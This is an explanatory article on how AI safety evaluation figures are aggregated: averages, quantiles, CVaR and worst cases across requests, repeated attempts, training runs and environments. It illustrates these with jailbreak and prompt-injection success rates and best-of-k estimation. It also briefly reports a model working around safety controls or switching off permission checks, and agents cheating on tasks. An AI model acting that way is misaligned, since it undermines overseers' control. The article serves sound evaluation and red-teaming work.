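# Averages and worst cases in AI safety claims: inputs, users, environments, training runs and time

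## What a safety claim averages over, and what it takes the worst case over

A safety claim describes how often an AI system does harm, or how bad the harm can get. For language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, most such claims rest on a safety evaluation, in which testers send the model a set of requests and judge each response harmful or harmless. The result is usually a single number, as in "the model refuses 99% of harmful requests". Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it, according to its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026).

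To interpret the 99%, a reader needs to know which requests the testers sent, how many times they tried each one, whose requests they were meant to resemble, and in what setting the model worked. The reader also needs to know whether a second model from the same training recipe would do as well, and whether the figure covers one conversation or a year of them. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, applies to AI evaluations two questions that biologists ask of any experiment: what the researchers measured, and what claims the measurement supports.

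Two models can have the same average refusal rate but very different worst cases. Suppose both are tested on the same 1,000 harmful requests. The first always answers ten of them and always refuses the other 990. The second has a 1% chance of answering any of the 1,000 each time it is asked. Both refuse 99% of the time on average, but someone who wants one of those ten answers gets it from the first model on the first try and would need about 100 tries on average with the second.

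### The six axes

An axis is one thing that varies between the cases a safety claim covers. Six of them matter for most claims about AI models.

- Request: what someone asks for. "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" and "How do I get a knife past airport security?" are different requests, and a model may handle one well and the other badly. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the rate of harmless responses to single messages was slightly lower than for the earlier Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.
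- Attempt: one go at a request. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a person who asks twice for a joke about penguins gets two different jokes. In the same way, a model may refuse a harmful request at noon and answer it a minute later.
- User: the person at the other end. In one household a parent looks up a recipe once a week while a teenager talks to the same assistant for hours every night. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a separate section on users under 18.
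- Environment: the setting in which the model works, including its standing instructions, its tools and the material it reads. An assistant that answers questions in a bank's app is in a different environment from one with access to somebody's mailbox. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where its standing instructions include safety instructions, than through the programming interface without any.
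- Training run: one execution of a training recipe with one random seed, the number that fixes the recipe's random choices. Two loaves from the same recipe come out a little different, and so do two models.
- Episode: one task or conversation from beginning to end. A drive to the shops carries a small chance of a crash, and thirty years of driving carry a much larger one. Episodes also differ in length. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, yet did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns.

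Testers can average over each axis, take the worst case over it, or hold it at one value. The last option is easy to overlook. A test of one finished model under one set of standing instructions fixes the training run and the environment, so its result may not hold for other training runs or environments.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, distinguish two axes, the inputs that bring out harmful outputs and the range of outputs a model may give to one input. They observe that most evaluations cover many inputs but sample only one or a few outputs for each. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model chose the most likely word at every step and answered once, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers let the same model choose words at random and drew 10,000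 responses to each of the same requests, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

Some published figures do come with their aggregation, the rule that turns many results along an axis into one number. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, labels its results on chemical and biological misuse as the chance of a break within one attempt. Its figure for cheating by AI agents is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios (a "run" here is one attempt at a task, not a training run). Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. An agent would get that score if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or if it cheated in 8% of the runs of every scenario, so even a well-labelled mean cannot distinguish these two cases.

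Some safety scores also combine results from several tests. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with a fifth that tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A model's score therefore depends on how well it refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and resists attacks.

### Mean, quantile, CVaR and maximum

Suppose testers score the harm done in each of ten conversations, with 0 for no harm and higher numbers for worse harm. Such a score is called a loss. The ten losses, in ascending order, are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 6, 20 and 70.

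| Aggregation | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the losses and divide by ten | 10 |
| 80% quantile | Find the smallest loss that at least 80% of the results do not exceed | 6 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), worst 20% | Average the worst two losses | 45 |
| Maximum | Take the largest loss | 70 |

The quantile marks where the bad tail begins, but it doesn't depend on how bad the scores beyond that point are. If the worst conversation had scored 700 instead of 70, the mean would rise to 73, the CVaR to 360 and the maximum to 700, but the quantile would still be 6. In finance, where the quantile is called value at risk, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) list this insensitivity to severity among its defects in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*.

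CVaR is the mean loss within the worst stated fraction of cases. Acerbi and Tasche call it expected shortfall and prove that the two are equal. Their definition also covers fractions that don't correspond to a whole number of results. The worst 25% of ten conversations is two and a half conversations, so the third-worst loss counts by half, and CVaR is (70 + 20 + 6/2) / 2.5 = 37.2. As the fraction shrinks, CVaR moves from the mean to the maximum. On these ten losses it is 10 for the worst 100%, 19.8 for the worst 50%, 45 for the worst 20%, and 70 for the worst 10% or any smaller fraction. It stays at 70 below 10% because a sample of ten has no detail about the tail beyond its single worst result.

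A small change in the stated fraction can move a quantile a long way. The 80% quantile of the list is 6 and the 81% quantile is 20. The corresponding CVaR rises only from 45 to 46.3, and Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR always changes continuously with the fraction.

The quantile of a combined risk can also exceed the sum of the quantiles of its parts. Suppose two software tools each have an independent 4% chance per day of causing a loss of 100. For either tool alone the 95% quantile is 0, because on 96% of days nothing happens. A product that contains both has a 7.84% chance per day of at least one loss, so its 95% quantile is 100. The CVaR for the worst 5% of days is 80 for each tool and 103.2 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the CVaR of a combined risk never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs of its parts.

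Many safety tests record only whether a response was harmful, so each loss is 1 or 0. If a model responds harmfully to one request out of 100, the mean loss is 0.01, the 95% quantile is 0, the CVaR for the worst 5% of requests is 0.2, and the maximum is 1. An evaluator could truthfully report a 99% refusal rate, a 20% failure rate on the five worst requests, or that the model failed to refuse a request it should have refused.

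### "For all" and "there exists"

With two axes, the order of the steps starts to matter. The same problem occurs in ordinary sentences. "For every door in the building there exists a key that opens it" is true of most buildings, while "There exists a key that opens every door" is true only if there is a master key. The second sentence implies the first, but the first doesn't imply the second, because each door may have its own key.

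Jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, come in both patterns. Every harmful request may have some jailbreak that works for it. A stronger claim is that there is a universal jailbreak, a single one that works for nearly all harmful requests.

Claims that use "for all" or "there exists" can be restated in terms of a maximum. "For all requests, the chance of failure is at most 1%" means that the maximum over requests is at most 1%. "There exists a request with a higher chance" means that the maximum is above 1%. Problems arise when a claim takes the maximum along one axis and the average along another.

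Suppose a training recipe is equally likely to produce the model from run A or the model from run B, and a test has two requests. The table gives the chance of a harmful response.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | 100% | 0% |
| Run B | 0% | 100% |

Averaging over runs first gives a 50% failure rate for each request, so the worst request fails 50% of the time. Taking the worst request in each run first gives a 100% failure rate for both runs, so the average is also 100%. No request fails in both runs, but whichever of the two models a company ships will always fail on one of the two requests.

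Now compare a second recipe, whose run C fails on both requests and whose run D fails on neither.

| Figure | Runs A and B | Runs C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Average over runs and requests | 50% | 50% |
| Worst request, after averaging over runs | 50% | 50% |
| Average over runs of each run's worst request | 100% | 50% |
| Worst run, after averaging over requests | 50% | 100% |

The first two figures are the same for both recipes, even though only the second can produce a flawless model, with a 50% chance of doing so.

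Runs A and B illustrate the general rule that the maximum of an average never exceeds the average of the maximum. If f(x, r) is the chance of failure on request x in run r, and W(r) is the largest such chance in run r, then for every request x, the average of f(x, r) over runs is at most the average of W(r) over runs.

1. For every request x and every run r, f(x, r) ≤ W(r), because W(r) is the largest value in that run.
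2. Averaging both sides over runs gives: average of f(x, r) ≤ average of W(r). This holds for every x, including the one that makes the left side largest.

The two sides are equal when the same request is the worst one in every run. They differ most when each run fails on a different request. With 1,000 requests and 1,000 equally likely runs, each of which fails on one request that no other run fails on, the left side (the worst request's failure rate averaged over runs) is 0.1%, and the right side (the average of each run's worst case) is 100%. This factor of 1,000 is the largest possible with 1,000 requests. In any run, the largest failure chance is at most the sum of the failure chances over all requests, so with n requests the right side is at most n times the left.

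The proof doesn't depend on the axes being requests and runs, so the rule holds for any pair of axes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that researchers had used the name "Top-1" for both sides of the rule when reporting attack success rates, the share of attack goals that a judge counts as met. Chu and colleagues, in an evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods, reported a "Top-1" rate that allows a different attack for each goal, which is an average over goals of a maximum over attacks. Yu and colleagues, who introduced a method called GPTFuzzer, used "Top-1" for the rate of the single best attack across all goals, which is a maximum over attacks of an average over goals. If there are two goals, and attack 1 works only on goal 1 and attack 2 only on goal 2, the first "Top-1" is 100% and the second is 50%.

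### Chance and choice

Some axes, such as the random seed, vary by chance, while a person sets the value on others. Someone who wants a harmful answer chooses the request and can keep changing it until something works. When the variation is due to chance, a mean can be read as a long-run frequency, provided cases are as common in the test as they are in practice. If an opponent chooses the cases, the mean over a test set reflects the testers' mix, which may differ from the opponent's. Angell and colleagues draw a related distinction between evaluations that collect a diverse set of prompts and evaluations that search for adversarial ones.

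The timing of the opponent's choice links this distinction to the order of maximum and average. In the example of runs A and B, if an opponent must choose one request before anyone knows which run will ship, either choice succeeds half the time, which is the maximum of the average. If the opponent can first test the finished model, they will find its weak request and succeed every time, which is the average of the maximum. This second opponent is an adaptive attacker, one who sees how the system responds and changes the attack accordingly.

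An axis can also combine chance and choice. When someone repeats a request, each response depends on chance, but the person chooses how many times to ask. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined 454 pairings of a prompt with a model in which the model had complied at least once. The median expected number of queries before the first compliance was 2, and 69% of the pairings produced compliance within five. The sample excludes prompts that the models always refused, so these figures are weak evidence about harmful requests in general. Judging by a single response misclassified 7.6% of all the prompts.

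A safety claim can also average over environments or take the worst case over them. An agent doing the same task may encounter an accident, such as a customer's badly scanned invoice, or an attack, such as a web page where somebody has planted instructions for any AI agent that visits.

### The set behind a worst case

A worst case is the most harmful value within some set of possibilities, so the phrase has no definite meaning until the set is specified. For example, the set might include repeated attempts at the same request. If a request has any chance of producing a harmful response, enough attempts will almost surely produce one. A worst case over unlimited attempts therefore treats a request that fails one time in a billion the same as one that fails half the time. With a limit of 10,000 attempts, the first has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, while the second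 is almost certain to produce one.

Enlarging a set can raise its maximum but never lower it, while the mean can move in either direction. Chouldechova and colleagues note that attack success rates that count the best of several attacks or settings generally rise with the number tried, so a team can report a more successful attack by trying more variants. They ask evaluators to specify a threat model that states the criteria for a successful attack, the distribution of goals, and the conditions on the attacker, such as resources and information.

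Reports that a search found nothing need the same care. In its account of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This doesn't establish that no such jailbreak exists, which would be a claim about every possible attack. A search covers only the attacks that somebody tried, and the severity of the worst of those is a lower bound on the severity of the worst possible attack.

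## Repeated attempts at the same request

A model may answer a request that it refused a minute earlier, so a test that sends each request once measures only how the model responds to people who give up after one refusal.

The request-level failure probability, p, is the chance that one sampled response to a fixed request is harmful. The one-shot rate is the share of requests that yield a harmful response on a single attempt, and it estimates the average of p over the requests. The best-of-k rate is the share of requests that yield at least one harmful response in k attempts ("best" from the attacker's point of view). Researchers call both rates the attack success rate (ASR), so an ASR is ambiguous unless the rule for counting attempts is also given.

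### From one attempt to many

If attempts at a request are independent and p stays the same, the chance of at least one harmful response follows in three steps.

1. One attempt is harmless with probability 1 − p.
2. All k attempts are harmless with probability (1 − p)^k.
3. At least one attempt is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a probability p of 1% of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in 10 attempts, 63.4% in 100 and 99.996% in 1,000. When p times the number of attempts, k, is well below 1, this chance grows almost in proportion to k, so ten attempts carry nearly ten times the risk of one. An attacker has a 50% chance of success after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after 299.

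Independence is a reasonable assumption when each attempt starts a fresh conversation. Within one long conversation, the model's earlier refusals become part of its input, so p may rise or fall. Suspending an account after a few flagged requests limits k without changing p, at least for attackers with only one account.

### The same average with different spreads

The formula applies to one request. Over a whole test set, the expected best-of-k rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k across requests, which can't be calculated from the average of p alone. The two models discussed earlier both refuse 99% of harmful requests. At 100 attempts per request, the even model, with p = 0.01 on every request, has a best-of-k rate of 63%. The all-or-nothing model, with p = 1 on 1% of requests and p = 0 on the rest, still has a rate of 1%, because repeating a request doesn't change the result if it always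 works or never does.

Every other spread of p gives a result between these two. For more than one attempt, the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downwards as p rises, so spreading p out around a fixed average lowers the average height of the curve. The even model therefore gives the upper limit. For the lower limit, (1 − p)^k is never larger than 1 − p, so a request's best-of-k chance is never smaller than p. A model with a one-shot rate of m thus has an expected best-of-k rate between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k. For a one-shot rate of 1% and 100 attempts, the range runs from 1% to 63%, and testers can narrow it only by repeating the same requests, not by sending more requests once each.

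Erik Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, once at each combination of four temperatures and five sampling seeds. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and a sampling seed fixes the random choices within a response (it is unrelated to the seed of a training run). Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 responses.

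Between 5% and 12% of requests changed label between seeds even at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most likely next word and the sampling seed should make no difference. Larsen suggests this is probably because graphics processors don't round numbers identically every time, which can change the model's choice between two words that are almost equally likely. Llama 3.1 8B produced exactly the same text under all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. The judge caused some of the label changes. Of the 81 requests that changed label for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, at least nine had five identical responses that the judge had labelled inconsistently.

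The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Among 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Part of the overall flip rate reflects movement between refusal and partial help. With three labels, the rate averaged 24.9% over the four models, but it fell to 11.4% when partial help counted as refusal and 17.8% when it counted as compliance.

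Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, which matched the majority label of all 20 responses 95% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. Matching the majority label is a sensible target for learning how a model usually responds, but a poor one for repeated attempts. A request with a 5% chance of a harmful response on each attempt has "refusal" as its majority label, yet it yields a harmful response within 100 attempts 99.4% of the time.

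### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Measuring a best-of-1,000 rate directly takes 1,000 responses per request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SABER, a method that needs fewer responses. It estimates how p is distributed across the requests and extrapolates the rate from that distribution.

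SABER assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The curve's height at p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean, here the one-shot rate, is α/(α + β). To find the share of requests that survive k attempts without a harmful response, one averages (1 − p)^k over this curve. The extra factor merely turns β into β + k, which gives

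surviving share = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)] ≈ C × k^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The best-of-k rate is 1 minus the surviving share.

For α = 1, the exact expression simplifies to β/(β + k). With β = 99, the one-shot rate is 1%, and after 100 attempts the surviving share is 99/199, or about half. The table compares this case with a more uneven Beta distribution and the two extremes, all with a one-shot rate of 1%.

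| Spread of p | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 on every request | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 99 | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| Beta, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 7.0% | 21.7% | 37.3% |
| p = 1 on 1% of requests, 0 elsewhere | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the even model, the surviving share falls exponentially, with every further 100 attempts multiplying it by 0.37. Under a Beta distribution it falls more slowly, as a power law, because the vulnerable requests fail early and the resistant ones remain. With α = 1 and β = 99, a request that has survived 100 attempts has a 0.5% chance of failing on the next one, half its initial chance. A tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the surviving share by about 10^(−α), which is 0.1 for α = 1 and 0.79 for α = 0.1, so risk grows faster with attempts when α is larger. In one passage, Feng and colleagues associate a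 small α with rapid growth, which contradicts their own formula.

To apply SABER, testers make n attempts at every request, count the harmful responses to each, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. The version that performed best then starts from the measured best-of-n rate and uses only α to extend it:

predicted best-of-N rate = 1 − (1 − best-of-n rate) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 60% of requests have failed within 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.4. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the share that has not failed is multiplied by 0.1^0.4, or 0.398, and drops from 40% to about 16%. The predicted share that fails within 1,000 attempts is therefore 84%.

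Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points. The error was 12.04 points for the baseline, which inserts each request's observed failure frequency p into 1 − (1 − p)^k, where k is the number of attempts. A request with a true failure probability of 0.5% per attempt has a 61% chance of showing no failure in 100 attempts. If it shows none, the baseline predicts that it will never fail, although it has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts.

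Nine of SABER's 12 predictions were too low, which is the more dangerous direction of error for a safety estimate because it understates the risk. The largest miss was a prediction of 82.5% against a measured rate of 88.6%. As the researchers point out, the fit also describes only one set of requests under one attack and one judge, and it has to be redone when any of these changes. The Beta curve also implies that the model eventually fails on every request, so it can't represent a model that has p = 0 on some of them. A tenfold extrapolation on two fairly small models is good evidence for the method at that range, but much weaker evidence for predictions at a million attempts.

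The experiments also showed that the ranking of attacks can depend on k. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM had a higher one-shot success rate than one called text augmentation, but text augmentation overtook it at 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, text augmentation had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%, as scored by the same judge. A team that ranks threats by one-shot rates would put these two in the wrong order for an attacker who makes 15 or more attempts.

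### Comparing attack success rates

Comparing two success rates is misleading when one allows many attempts at the same request and the other allows only one. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a case from Huang and colleagues, who compared their own attack, generation exploitation, with an established one, GCG, on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for generation exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

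Huang and colleagues tested generation exploitation by sampling eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the attack succeeded if the judge accepted it. For GCG, they generated only one response per request. The 0.89 for generation exploitation is therefore essentially a best-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 for GCG is a one-attempt rate. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, 392 attempts will produce at least one 98% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence about which attack is better. GCG produces a series of 500 candidate inputs as it runs, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would give it credit for the best of 392 of them.

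They then reran the experiment on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models with the same 100 requests, this time drawing 49 responses under each of the 49 settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. This partly contradicts Huang and colleagues, who had thought that certain settings made the models more vulnerable in the one-shot sense.

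The spread of p explains this. As temperature rose, p fell on many requests, while more requests moved from practically zero to slightly above it. Such a shift can raise the best-of-49 rate without changing the one-shot rate. For example, if one of six requests has p = 100% and the other five have p = 0, both rates are 16.7%. If p then drops to 90% on the vulnerable request and rises to 2% on each of the other five, the one-shot rate is still 16.7%, but the best-of-49 rate is 69%, because each of the five has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 49 attempts.

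Repeating a request unchanged can be a strong attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model the 160 unmodified requests from Chu and colleagues' evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods, repeating each one 50 times at temperature 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. In the original evaluation, which allowed each method about 50 attempts, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model, give or take 4 points, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two evaluations used different judges, so the methods can't be ranked exactly, but the results support the researchers' recommendation that anyone who reports a best-of-k rate for a new jailbreak should show that it beats sending the unmodified request k times.

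Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that it make sense to compare the underlying quantities. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one would fail this condition however many patients it enrolled. Comparing a best-of-392 success rate with a one-shot rate fails it for the same reason. The second condition, measurement validity, requires each reported rate to be a sound measurement of its quantity.

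A test of harmful requests can lack validity because some of the requests are not harmful. The 160 supposedly harmful requests include a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any provider's rules. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, the researchers considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The 83% figure for plain repetition therefore includes some answers that nobody needed to prevent.

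Judges can also distort a comparison. If a judge catches a share t of the truly harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, a system with a true one-shot rate of r gets an expected score of t × r + f × (1 − r). In an example from the paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge has t = 90% and f = 30% on one system, and t = 76% and f = 16% on the other, so their expected scores are 60% and 46%.

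Repeated attempts produce more false alarms as well as more real failures. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, it will record at least one false success on about 63% of the requests that a model refused in all 100 attempts. A tester who counts any flagged response as a success should therefore check them by hand, or at least with a second judge.

### What developers publish by number of attempts

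Some developers now report how attack success changes with the number of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email it has to summarise. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released with the model, gives results on a benchmark built with Gray Swan, two government institutes and other developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which were selected because they worked well across several models.

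| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if p were equal everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The last column applies 1 − (1 − p)^15 to the published one-attempt rate, p. All three models' published fifteen-attempt rates are lower than this calculation gives, as expected if some scenarios are easier to attack than others. The difference is largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its attack success rate falls from about 15 times that of Opus 5 at one attempt to 10 times at fifteen. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because Anthropic rounds the small rates and doesn't specify how it draws the attempts from the collection of attacks. Opus 5 is also no longer the newest Claude model, since the models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)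 came out in November.

An "attempt" in these tests is an attack on a scenario, and successive attempts may use different attacks rather than repeat identical words. The formula still works if p is the chance that a randomly drawn attack succeeds in a given scenario, but p then averages over attacks as well as the model's random choices.

For coding and for computer use, where the agent operates a graphical interface, Anthropic reports two rates. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attack attempts that succeeded. The scenario-level, or best-of-200, rate is the share of scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts. These figures are for models without additional safeguards, against an attacker that had adapted its attacks to the test scenarios. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

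| Test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios expected if p were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding, thinking | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use, thinking | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use, thinking | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use, no thinking | 6.21% | 9 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

Opus 5 has almost the same attempt-level rate in coding and in computer use, but the risk is distributed very differently. In computer use, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in a single scenario where about one attempt in 13 worked. All 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed. The 0.54% figure would badly mislead a company whose agent does something similar to the weak scenario, and it would be too pessimistic for most others.

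The two results for Opus 4.8 show that which configuration looks safer can also depend on the rate used. With thinking, more attempts succeeded but fewer scenarios failed. A difference of two scenarios out of 14 may well be chance, but a reader who saw only one of the columns wouldn't know that the safety ranking differs between them.

Results for an older model show how much the success rate can rise with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that, in a graphical interface with thinking and without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. If every scenario without safeguards had a 17.8% chance of success per attempt, an attacker would almost certainly have broken all of them within 50 attempts. About a fifth remained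 unbroken after 200, so their chance of success per attempt must have been far lower. In a constrained coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded in 200 attempts.

A success rate reported for a "Best-of-N" attacker may be a percentage of individual attacks rather than of environments. When testing its browser extension, Anthropic gave its "Best-of-N" attacker 100 attempts per environment, but calculated the success rate as a percentage of the attacks that each model encountered. With 100 environments and 100 attacks in each, a 1% success rate could mean one success in every environment or 100 successes in a single one. The best-of-100 rate, which is the percentage of environments with at least one success, would be 100% in the first case and 1% in the second.

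The realistic size of k depends on the attacker's situation. Anthropic describes its 200-attempt tests as deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment and risk detection each time they try. But it also notes that one malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes the page. An attacker who doesn't care whose agent is compromised gets a new attempt with every visitor, and no single victim sees more than one attempt.

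### Useful work: pass@k and pass^k

The same choice arises in evaluations of useful work, except that success is the desired outcome. For a task such as writing a program, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k and pass^k is s^k.

Testers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of trials. Putting the observed success rate into the pass@k formula gives an estimate that is too low on average, for the same reason that a spread in p lowers the best-of-k rate. Feng and colleagues describe an alternative that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021 for code-writing models. If c of n trials succeeded, the estimate is the chance that k trials picked at random from the n include at least one success. This equals 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n,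 k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 10 trials and k = 5, this method gives 78%, while the simple formula gives 67%. The method needs at least k trials per task, so it can't estimate the success rate for 1,000 attempts from 100 trials.

The spread across tasks matters here too. Two agents may both succeed 90% of the time:

| Agent | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
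| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | almost 100% | 35% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% |

A programmer with good automatic checks can run the first agent ten times, throw away the failures and keep a program that works, so pass@10 is the relevant figure. A clinic that lets an agent book appointments can't throw away wrong bookings once patients have received them. The clinic would do better with the second agent, provided it knows which tasks not to give that agent.

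If success means refusing a harmful request, the best-of-k rate is 1 minus pass^k. A model that refuses a request 99% of the time has a pass^100 of 37%. A developer that reports programming skill as pass@10 and refusals from a single attempt has chosen the more flattering measure in both cases.

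## Requests, and attackers who choose them

A failure rate over requests depends on who chose the requests. Customers ask for what they need, testers pick requests that cover a list of harms, and attackers look for requests that make the model fail. Developers call all the resulting figures failure rates, although each measures something different.

### Four failure rates

Let p(x) be the probability of failure on request x, and let a(x) be x after someone has reworked it with attack a.

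| Rate | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic rate | Σ D(x) p(x), where D(x) is the share of real requests that are x | How many harmful responses will the service give next month? |
| Benchmark rate | (1/n) Σᵢ p(xᵢ), over n harmful requests that testers chose | How does the model respond to people who openly ask for harmful things? |
| Fixed-attack rate | (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(aⱼ(xᵢ)), over n requests and m attacks that testers chose in advance | Do known attacks still work? |
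| Adaptive rate | (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ(B), where qᵢ(B) is the chance that an attacker who sees the system's replies gets a harmful response to request xᵢ within budget B | How often does a determined attacker succeed? |

The budget may be set in messages, money or hours. Because a measured adaptive rate comes from a search, it is only a lower bound on the rate the best attacker could achieve with the same budget.

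The traffic rate can be far lower than the benchmark rate. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, one in 10,000 of them is harmful, and the model fails on 3% of the harmful ones and none of the others. The model then gives 300 harmful responses a day, a traffic rate of 0.0003%. If harmful requests become twice as common, the traffic rate doubles even though the model has not changed.

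Anthropic published several of these rates for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without some of those safeguards, for vetted partners. Fable 5's benchmark rate was 3.06% through the programming interface without standing instructions. Its fixed-attack rate was 0% when an outside partner tried harmful cybersecurity requests with 30 public jailbreaks. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could take up to 400 turns and go back after a block, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Claude Opus 4.8 under its default safeguards.

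Fable 5's 0% in the jailbreak test and 3.06% on the benchmark are not directly comparable, so the lower figure doesn't show that jailbreaks make the model safer. The benchmark covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, while the jailbreak test covered only cybersecurity, where the model has additional protection. The nearest published figure to a traffic rate is for the later Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic found working around safety controls or switching off permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored internal completions. Those failures happened during ordinary tasks, with no attacker, so a benchmark of harmful requests would have missed them.

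### The worst 5% of a benchmark

Testers usually average a benchmark's scores over its requests, but they can also look at the tail of the score distribution. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) gave eleven models 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three other language models judged each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, giving four scores, h₁ to h₄, between 0 and 1. The researchers combined these into one harm score, H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄), and then took L = −log(1 − H). This stretches the top of the scale, so a harm score of 0.5 becomes 0.69 and a score of 0.99 becomes 4.6.

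| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of L | 0.463 | 0.449 |
| CVaR of L, worst 5% of prompts | 3.499 | 3.782 |
| 95% interval for that CVaR | 3.15 to 3.83 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| CVaR of H, worst 5% of prompts | 0.962 | 0.965 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a 3% lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but an 8% higher CVaR. Its worst 5% of prompts contribute about 0.19 to its mean of 0.449. On the remaining 95%, it averages about 0.27, compared with 0.30 for Gemini, so it did slightly better on most prompts and slightly worse on the worst ones.

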